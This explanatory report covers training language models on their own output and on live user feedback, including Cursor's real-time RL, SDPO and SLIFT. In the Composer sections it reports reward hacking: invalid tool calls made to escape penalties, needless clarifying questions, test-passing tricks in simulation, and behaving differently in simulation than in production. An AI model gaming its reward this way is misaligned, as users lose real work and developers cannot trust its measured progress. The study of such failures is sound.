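A model can learn from its own output without a better teacher if a reliable checker selects the correct solutions. If a model solves each problem in a set on 20% of tries and makes 16 independent attempts at each, the chance of at least one success per problem is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The checker can then pick out correct solutions to nearly all the problems, and training on them makes such solutions more likely on the first try. The checker's rate of accepting failures, f, is close to zero, so lesson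 precision is high even when most attempts fail.

The bell-curve argument doesn't apply when a checker selects the training data, because it requires an unselected sample. In that argument, generations differ only by sampling error, which carries no information about the truth and so can only make the model less accurate. With a checker, an attempt's chance of entering the training data depends on whether it is correct, which pushes each generation toward correct answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data was much more useful than the unchecked whole, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples. The PleIAs researchers used a related method for arithmetic, putting new numbers into about 3,000 problem templates and re-evaluating the symbolic solution each time. This step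 still involved a language model, which they chose for its accuracy in mathematics.

The check has to come from outside the model and measure the right thing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that selecting text by scores such as likelihood or confidence often speeds up the loss of variety. With the bell curve, if each generation keeps only the half of its sample nearest the middle, about 14% of the variance remains after one generation, roughly what a typical run without selection has left after 100. A model's confidence measures how ordinary an answer is as much as how correct it is, so selecting by confidence discards unusual correct answers and keeps common mistakes.

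*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that repeated training on data screened by an external checker improves a model at first, but that in the long run the model converges on the knowledge built into the checker. A biased checker therefore leads the model away from the truth. Bias is much less of a worry with a proof checker, which applies fixed rules of logic, than with a language model that grades essays. It is a greater worry still when a system judges its own lessons over many nights, as Kongsilp's small assistant did in some runs.

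A checker can only select from what the model produces. If the chance of solving a problem is 1 in 10,000, 16 attempts will succeed about 0.16% of the time, so the training data will be mostly problems the model could already solve. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple bell-curve generator, that sampling and filtering is very unlikely to find valid examples outside the kinds the model usually produces. More attempts help, as do easier versions of a problem that lead up to the hard one, but both take computation or human effort.

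A checker also cannot filter out traits it does not test for. A program that passes its tests will enter the training data even if its comments mention gremlins, its code is unnecessarily long, or its tone is condescending. If such a habit is common among the accepted solutions, the next model learns it too. Developers can add a filter for each habit they know about, but OpenAI did not know to look for mentions of goblins until people had noticed them.

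## Cursor's coding models, retrained within hours on users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, and its makers have published the clearest commercial example of a company updating a model's weights from live use. They first did this in 2025 with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. By March 2026 they were doing it with Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, and releasing new versions as little as five hours apart. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026).

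Programmers judge the model's code by keeping or discarding it, which is better evidence than a thumbs-up but weaker than a test that runs the code. All the published results of the live training are Cursor's own figures.

### When Tab should show a suggestion

Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change. The editor may show this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and even a perfect model often couldn't predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

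GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate filter to hold back bad suggestions. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, a small statistical model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab not to produce bad suggestions.

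In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, rewards of 1 − c and −c put the threshold at c, so developers can set how confident the model must be by choosing c. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

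The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. At a hypothetical starting acceptance rate of 30%, 100 old suggestions would result in 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, while the 79 new ones would result in 30 and 49.

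### Why the records should come from the current version

Cursor trains Tab with a reinforcement learning method called a policy gradient. The direction in which to move the weights θ is

∇J(θ) = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction of change in the weights that makes a more likely, so an accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction and a rejected one moves them in the opposite direction.

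The average has to be taken over actions that the current model takes. Suppose a version makes suggestion A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and users accept 40% of A suggestions and 10% of B suggestions. The logged acceptance rate is 37%. If an update makes A and B equally common, the real rate falls to 25%, but the rate in the old log is still 37%. Developers can correct for this by counting each record of B five times and each record of A a little over half. But a few lucky acceptances of B then have a large effect, and reweighting can't provide records of suggestions the old version never made. Cursor therefore releases each version quickly and collects new records, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab.

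Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that old data also makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If users dislike long explanations, training on fresh data shortens them only until users are content. Training on old data would keep shortening them in response to complaints about a version that nobody uses any more.

Even fresh records cover only the suggestions that users saw. If Tab stops offering a certain kind of edit, programmers can't show that they would now accept it, and retraining can pick this up only if the model's output still varies enough to include such an edit occasionally.

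### One five-hour cycle

Composer works as an agent. Given a request, it searches and edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. Most of its ability comes from earlier training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1.04 trillion parameters, pretrained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Live training, which Cursor calls real-time RL, is an addition to this. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle:

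1. Programmers use the current version, and the editor records how they respond. A cycle draws on billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Software turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

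The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its instructions are only 390 characters long. Cursor also tests how a model handles ambiguous requests, how good its code is, and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

Testing every version before release is a safeguard, but small losses could still get through when releases are this frequent. One release every five hours adds up to 144 in a month. If each made the model 0.1% worse, no single test would be likely to detect it, yet the model would be about 13% worse by the end of the month. Comparing each new version with one from months earlier, as well as with the previous one, would catch this, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention doing so.

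Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* covers other limits of live training. It is an interview with Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training. In a simulation, a model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task. If 14 of 16 succeed, the task is clearly manageable and the other two attempts went wrong somewhere. A live request gets only one attempt, and a failure may only mean that the task was hard. This makes the signal noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of data. Cassano calls the process "pretty inefficient", partly because expensive processors sit idle between steps.

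Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation because a bad attempt there wastes some computing time instead of ending up in somebody's project. The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people won't use a poor one and so won't provide feedback. Dzhulgakov describes the live stage as the cherry on top.

### The trial on Composer 1.5

Cursor A/B tested live training on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

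| Measure | Change | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | Fewer attempts at difficult edits, or less checking by users |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Users who give up without complaining |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | Less thorough work |

All three improvements are modest. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before and the reported change is relative, the new figure would be about 82%.

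Users can keep a larger share of a model's edits without any edit getting better. Suppose 80 of 100 requests call for easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 call for risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Overall, users keep 80%. If the model stops attempting half of the risky edits, users keep 76 of 90, or 84%, but the model is less useful. There is no evidence that this explains the trial result, but Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

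The trial also did not measure whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain. Code can stay in a project simply because nobody has looked at it since. Cursor could check its quality by asking reviewers to examine kept edits from both versions without knowing which was which, then counting the bugs and rewrites some months later. The trial relied on much the same user reactions as the training, as happened with the flattering ChatGPT update.

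### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer raised its reward without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for them.

Simple numbers show the incentive. If success earns +1 and failure −1, an ordinary attempt with a chance p of success earns on average

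p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an honest attempt with probability p of success averages 2p − 1. A broken tool call is discarded and scores 0, so breaking the call is the better choice whenever p is below one half. On a task with a 20% chance of success, for example, an honest attempt averages −0.6. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If broken calls also score −1, they can never beat an honest attempt, whose average is never below −1.

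The model does not need to plan any of this. Each failure on a hard task makes ordinary attempts at such tasks slightly less likely, and some of the lost probability will go to broken tool calls, which training never made less likely. Cursor deliberately built the same incentive into Tab by giving a reward of 0 for showing nothing. Showing nothing is a good choice when an autocomplete suggestion is uncertain, but a broken tool call does not help someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug.

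In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. If the reward were +1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, Composer would ask whenever its chance of a good edit was below one half, and the share of requests that led to edits would stabilize. But a quirk in Cursor's actual reward meant that "the incentive never reverses", and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply.

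Cursor has not published the formula, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose good edits and questions both earn 0 and bad edits earn −1. An edit with probability p of being good then earns p − 1 on average, so asking is better unless the edit is certain to succeed. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, without saying how. It could have penalised questions. In the version with +1 and −1, a penalty of 0.4 would make editing worthwhile once p exceeded 30%. Too high a penalty would bring back the over-eager editing that Cursor wants to avoid, so somebody still has to decide how often the model should ask.

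### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more loopholes to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward can contain one. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts developers to the flaw that the model exploited.

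Some of Cursor's experience with simulations supports this. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a kind of task in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. In one case Composer recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. These tricks work because the answer existed before the agent deleted it, which is rarely the case when a customer wants a new feature. Cassano also says in the interview that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulation that it doesn't use in production. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and production.

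However, Jackson and colleagues make this argument on the condition that "our reward truly captures what users want". In both of Composer's live hacks, the reward did not. Users presumably noticed the broken calls and needless questions, but their annoyance didn't lower the reward enough to stop either habit. Cursor discovered the fall in editing through monitoring, which is also how it found the tricks in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, staff also noticed during simulated training that the model left long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. On this evidence, cheating comes to light because somebody is watching the right measurement, whether the users are real or simulated.

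Users' reactions can't reveal faults that users don't notice. Suppose 80% of edits are secure and 20% contain a hidden security flaw, and users keep 90% of the secure edits and 85% of the flawed ones. About 81% of the kept edits are then secure, so the users' choices have taught the model almost nothing about security. Training can even favour worse code if it is more convenient. A hurried programmer may prefer an edit that suppresses an error message to one that fixes the cause but changes five files. If users keep 95% of such shortcuts and 90% of the proper repairs, training will favour the shortcuts.

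Programmers can run and read the code, so they can judge the result better than a customer who can't see whether an airline has changed a booking. But as agents write more of the code, programmers have less time to check each edit, and keeping code they haven't read is weaker evidence that it's good. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development.

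Simulated tasks have the opposite strengths. Their tests can reject code that a user would have kept, but they cannot show whether an explanation was annoying or whether the user wanted an edit at all. Training on both simulated tasks and user reactions, as Cursor does, therefore makes more sense than relying on either alone, although ordinary tests miss many security flaws and reveal little about how easy the code is to maintain.

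### What later releases report

In later announcements, Cursor credits simulated training with most of its models' improvement. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not describe live updates, even though Cursor was using them by then. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. That gain can't be compared directly with a 2.28% rise in kept edits, but it fits Dzhulgakov's description of live training as a finishing touch.

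Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and added written hints at the points where an attempt had gone wrong. The Composer 2.5 announcement doesn't mention real-time RL either. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Cursor's training produces competitive models, but we can't tell from such rankings how much live use contributed.

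Cursor also uses users' sessions to train later models, a slower process than live updating. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a model built jointly with SpaceXAI, reports training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers worked with agents. A footnote says that an old copy of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the training data, giving Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The technical report had said that drawing tasks from private sessions completely avoided this kind of contamination. The mistake also matters for live updates, because CursorBench is one of the tests used to decide whether to release them. Cursor said it had removed the code from the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

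The next two models continue in the same direction. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training data written by models and checked by other models, and reinforcement learning on prepared tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither mentions training on live feedback. Cursor may still use it, since the announcement of Composer 2 also left it out.

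Other companies' published methods are mostly slower or less direct. Copilot used a filter to decide whether to show a suggestion, but this didn't change the underlying model. Meta trained separate experimental versions of its model on users' heart emojis, but not in a continuous cycle. Dzhulgakov says that his company, Fireworks, helps many customers with reinforcement learning. He thinks companies should train models against their own products, though Fireworks sells the means to do it. Contracts may also restrict which records a company can use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the December agreement to keep OpenAI's models in the editor includes stronger protections on how their outputs can be used.

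Longer tasks will make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets one much later. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening its cycle for stability and will have to lengthen it again. Rewarding the model for code that lasts would also delay feedback. If Cursor waited two weeks to see whether an edit survived, a model updated every five hours would have been updated about 67 times by then, and many security flaws take longer than two weeks to discover.

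## Training a model on what users say next

Cursor turns a programmer's reaction into a number, and a thumbs-down conveys little more than a number would. But in ordinary conversations, people often explain quite precisely what was wrong with an answer, unprompted. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such messages without ratings, a separate reward model or corrected answers.

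Their method relies on in-context learning, since a model that reads a complaint can often work out what a better answer would have been. To make that improvement last, the researchers use the same model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees the user's next message, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. Here the model is its own teacher, so the researchers call their version self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

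### From a complaint to a signal for each token

Let x be the conversation up to the user's request, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The software runs the same answer through the model twice, with and without o, and notes the probability of each token. The signal for token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens of y) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens of y) ]

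Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the signals might be:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Signal |
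|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have ended. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

The full objective compares all the possible next tokens at each position, using the KL divergence:

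loss = Σ_i KL( student's probabilities at i ‖ teacher's probabilities at i )

The KL divergence is the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first set, and it is zero when they match. Suppose the only options after "YES" are a comma and the end of the answer. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the comma 0.05 and the end 0.95. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. If training lowers the student's probability for the comma to 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.14. The software treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher.

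The wording of the teacher's prompt matters because a complaint about a long answer is most likely to follow a long answer, so a model that treated the complaint purely as evidence would predict a long answer. The prompt avoids this by presenting o as a future user message and telling the model to use it as a guide.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of the conversations contained a follow-up message, which gave about 50,000 training examples. They trained four small open models and tested them on general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0), instructions that software can check (IFEval), hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) and knowledge (MMLU-Pro). For the last row of the table, they trained on a random sample of conversations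 that had not been filtered for feedback.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
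| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of these gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so 1.1 points is about six of them. Qwen3-4B's large gain on AlpacaEval came with a loss on a test of hard prompts, and another language model judges both tests. Still, the follow-up messages clearly contributed to the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older models had written those answers.

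The personalisation results are stronger. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. The user preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

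In each test, though, the same language model played the user and judged the results, and it was told to ignore factual correctness when judging. The tests therefore show that the trained model can quickly learn a style, but not whether its answers stay accurate. A method that can change a model's style in 50 messages could presumably also teach it something harmful fairly quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO by itself can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

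### When the user or the teacher is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 without the reply and 0.3 with it, the signal is about −1.1, and training makes the right answer less likely. If the probability stays at 0.9 with the reply, the signal is zero and the user's error does no harm. The harm therefore depends on how easily the model changes its answer when a user objects, as GPT-5.4-mini often did in the pressure test described earlier.

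The teacher can also produce a misleading signal from a sensible message. Unrelated follow-ups seem to be a minor problem. When a user asked for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero. Related requests are harder to handle. In another example, a user asked for a formal rewrite of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write work emails more formally as a result. That is an improvement if the friendly first draft was a mistake, but if most people would have liked it, the model has learned to apply one person's taste to everyone.

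Interpreting users' replies better would not remove the problem entirely. The researchers prove, under assumptions they call idealised, that the average signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden satisfaction with it, minus a normalising term. Even if those assumptions held, the method would maximise what users want, which is what went wrong when ChatGPT flattered its users.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much usable feedback real conversations contain. They had a language model check whether each user's first reaction was about the answer, supported by the conversation, and specific enough to act on. In training data with simulated users, 97.0% of reactions passed, compared with 50.4% in data from real users, or 54.0% after adjusting for differences in task type. Tests with simulated users, including the personalisation tests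 above, therefore probably make this kind of learning look easier than it is.

Li and colleagues also ran SDPO on 15,000 examples of real feedback. Both of their models got worse on all four measures, which conflicts with the earlier results. Data quality alone can't easily explain this, because Kleine Buening's Qwen3-8B had performed fairly well with unfiltered conversations. Li and colleagues used a different selection of examples, trained a small set of added weights, and were testing SDPO as a rival to their own method. The gains seem to depend at least on details of the setup.

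### Deciding how far a correction should reach

The rival method, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate points before learning from it. In the paper's example, a message contains a factual correction, a reminder about length, a wish for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem. The model classifies each point by whether a fully valid answer to the original request could leave it out.

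- **Fix:** every valid answer must satisfy the point. The factual correction and the length limit belong here.
- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request but optional, like the kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for the original answer, like the poem.

Only Fix points change the model's default behaviour. A set of added weights, the Generalist, learns them through the same self-distillation as before, with an extra term that holds it close to the original model. Spec points train a second set, the Specialist, which reads the request and the Generalist's answer and either leaves the answer alone or proposes a refinement. The Generalist then makes one revision if necessary. For Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues report:

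| Measure | Original | SDPO | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench (trained on simulated feedback) | 49.2 | 49.6 | 55.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (trained on real feedback) | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| IFEval (real feedback) | 82.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 |
| Wins against the logged answers (real feedback) | 77.4 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (real feedback) | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 |

The training data had to include examples in which the right decision was to leave the answer alone. Without them, the IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2. Training the Generalist on Fix and Spec points together also lowered its IFEval and AlpacaEval scores by about three points each.

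SLIFT still relies on the model's own reading of what users say. An independent language model agreed with 92% of the Fix labels in the simulated data but only 84% in the real data, so roughly one in six of the real replies labelled as requirements may have been optional, irrelevant or unclear. The labels may stop some false corrections. A model that is highly confident that Canberra is Australia's capital can reject "Sydney" as incompatible with a valid answer, but an uncertain model may well label the mistake a Fix and learn it.

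### Writing the lesson down first

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model reads records of its own attempts and writes down general lessons before training. A frozen copy of the model then serves as the teacher, with these lessons in its input, and the student learns to match it without them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the technique for this second stage. An agent could instead keep the lessons and look them up, but they take up input space, and in these experiments their benefit levelled off as they accumulated.

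The Microsoft researchers describe the method as a way to learn from deployment, but they tested it on two small text games. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target. The prompt omitted the rules, so the model had to infer them from messages about what each move did.

| Share of games won | Original | Lessons in the input | After training on the lessons |
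|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Raw records of play were far less useful. In Sokoban, they raised the success rate to 10.9% when placed in the input and to 7.8% after training. The small model also benefited less from a larger model's lessons than from its own. In Frozen Lake, training on the larger model's lessons gave a success rate of 22.7%, compared with 31.1% for its own. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been too advanced for the smaller one.

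People could remove a mistaken lesson before training builds it into the model's weights, although the experiments included no such check. The games also gave accurate feedback, such as a message that the player has fallen into a hole. A user's complaint may be wrong, and the model that summarises it can add more errors.

### Why learning one thing disturbs another

Training a model on a correct answer can still make it worse at other tasks, because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and it multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. In an old task, the inputs are (1, 1) and the model correctly answers 2. In a new task, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is also 2, but the model answers 1. Only the first weight affects the new answer, so training raises that weight to 2. The model then gets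 the new task right but answers 3 on the old one.

Interference depends on how the tasks overlap. If the new inputs had been (1, −1), training would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, and the old answer would still be 2. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, saw something similar in language models. After self-distillation in one subject, performance mostly improved on tasks very similar or very dissimilar to the training material, and fell most on tasks in between. Training on maths, for example, lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%.

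**Replay** keeps earlier examples in the training mix. In the two-weight model, training on both examples together finds weights of 2 and 0, which solve both tasks. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) used replay while a model was in service. Qwen3-8B had to obey rules in its system prompt while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, over 100 scenarios in five batches. Its success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with SDPO and replay, but was 24.1% when it only had earlier examples in its input. Forgetting, the average drop from the best score on an earlier batch to the final score on that batch, was 4.2 points with SDPO and 8.9 with examples in the input.

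This buffer discarded records after a set number of updates, so it could not protect skills the model had before deployment. The test also measured forgetting only within one kind of task. With a simpler reinforcement learning method, performance improved as the maximum age of the records rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the records came from a version of the model too unlike the current one.

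**Small add-on weight sets** such as LoRA limit how the model can change. LoRA modifies a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights by adding the product of two thin tables to it. With a width of 64, the thin tables contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million. Developers can remove the add-on and get the old model back exactly, but while it is attached, it can affect every answer, including those on unrelated subjects.

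**On-policy data**, examples written by the current version of the model, helps because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training on its own successes mostly strengthens A. If it reaches 90% success with A and B in the same proportions as before, its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.77. If it instead reaches 90% by imitating a textbook that only uses B, the divergence is about 3.86. The larger change is more likely to disturb other skills. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, training on the student's own answers kept its IFEval score close to the original, while training on the teacher's answers steadily lowered it.

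### Changing domains and changing facts

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) raised hopes that self-distillation on such data would largely solve the problem. In the paper, the teacher was the same model as the student, but with a demonstration in its input. One model trained this way learned three skills in turn and kept them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on examples quickly damaged earlier skills.

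Wang and colleagues got much worse results across four subjects (maths, science, tool use and coding). They compared SDPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes several attempts at a task and rewards the better ones. SDPO learned faster at first, raising the competition maths score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. After all four subjects, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every subject.

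With on-policy data, the model trains on its own answers, but the teacher determines the direction of the change. A teacher that has seen a worked solution may favour a different method, or just a certain layout, even when the student's method was equally good. The student then changes more than the task requires. If the teacher is updated from the student, it can also learn the student's quirks and reinforce them. In Wang's experiments, moving the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at every step led to a collapse after the third subject. The researchers studied tasks with checkable answers, and users' messages are presumably a noisier guide.

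Two fixes helped in the maths experiments. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the competition score from 34.4% to 55.0%. The other fix kept only the strongest directions of the weight change and applied them at half strength. This lowered the maths score from 56.4% to 50.2%, but brought the logic puzzle score back up from 74.5% to 79.4%.

Changing facts pose the opposite problem, because the model has to give up some of what it knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested both situations on Qwen3-8B. Its version of self-distillation, which used the model from the previous stage as teacher, was the only one of eight methods to finish a sequence of three domains with every score at or above its starting level. In a second test, training on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia lowered the self-distilled model's score on unchanged facts from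 about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Among the methods that change weights, GRPO did best, averaging 1.6 points above the original model on the task. An old version of the model can help preserve skills but is a poor guide to which facts are out of date.

SDPO caused the least forgetting in Fallah's experiment but far more than GRPO in Wang's. The most likely reason is that Fallah's batches all trained the same skill, while Wang's moved from one subject to another. A public assistant gets questions about maths, emails and code on the same day, so training on its conversations would mix subjects more evenly than Wang's sequence did and provide some of the benefit of replay. The assistant would also go through far more rounds of training than the handful in these experiments, and each round's teacher would come from a model that previous rounds had already changed.

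## A small assistant retrained every night for up to a year

Most of the experiments above stopped after a few updates. Kongsilp followed a small assistant through many more in 127 simulated runs, most lasting 14 days and six lasting a year. These runs mainly compared different judges.

### The daily cycle and the two test environments

The assistant was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, or 1.7 billion in some runs of the last experiment. Models of this size can run on a phone or laptop, so a user's data need never leave the device. The original weights stayed fixed, and everything the assistant learned went into a small LoRA add-on. One day went as follows:

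1. The assistant attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt.
2. The judge decided which attempts became lessons.
3. Overnight, training made the assistant more likely to repeat the accepted attempts. It mixed the new lessons with recent ones, up to a limit of 150 training examples.
4. The updated assistant took an exam, a fixed set of tasks that it never trained on. Some experiments held the exam every few days.

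The first four experiments used a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. A user might ask for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant had 15 steps to search, browse and buy. The shop scored each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the request, and an attempt that scored below 50 counted as a failure.

The assistant learned little there except to finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks and mostly ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of training on true successes, it bought something on 99%, usually within about three steps. Its purchases matched the requests no better than before (63 out of 100 after training, compared with 67 before). In runs that collapsed, the assistant bought something on only 4% of tasks.

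The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change bookings or orders, and it must follow a written policy. A program then checks the final state of the database to see whether the agent did the task.

| Judge | Who decides | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | The result |
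| Stated verdict | A fixed rule | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, with no risk of misreading it |
| Self | The assistant | Its own steps and what it bought |
| Self with user's words | The assistant | The same, plus what the user said |
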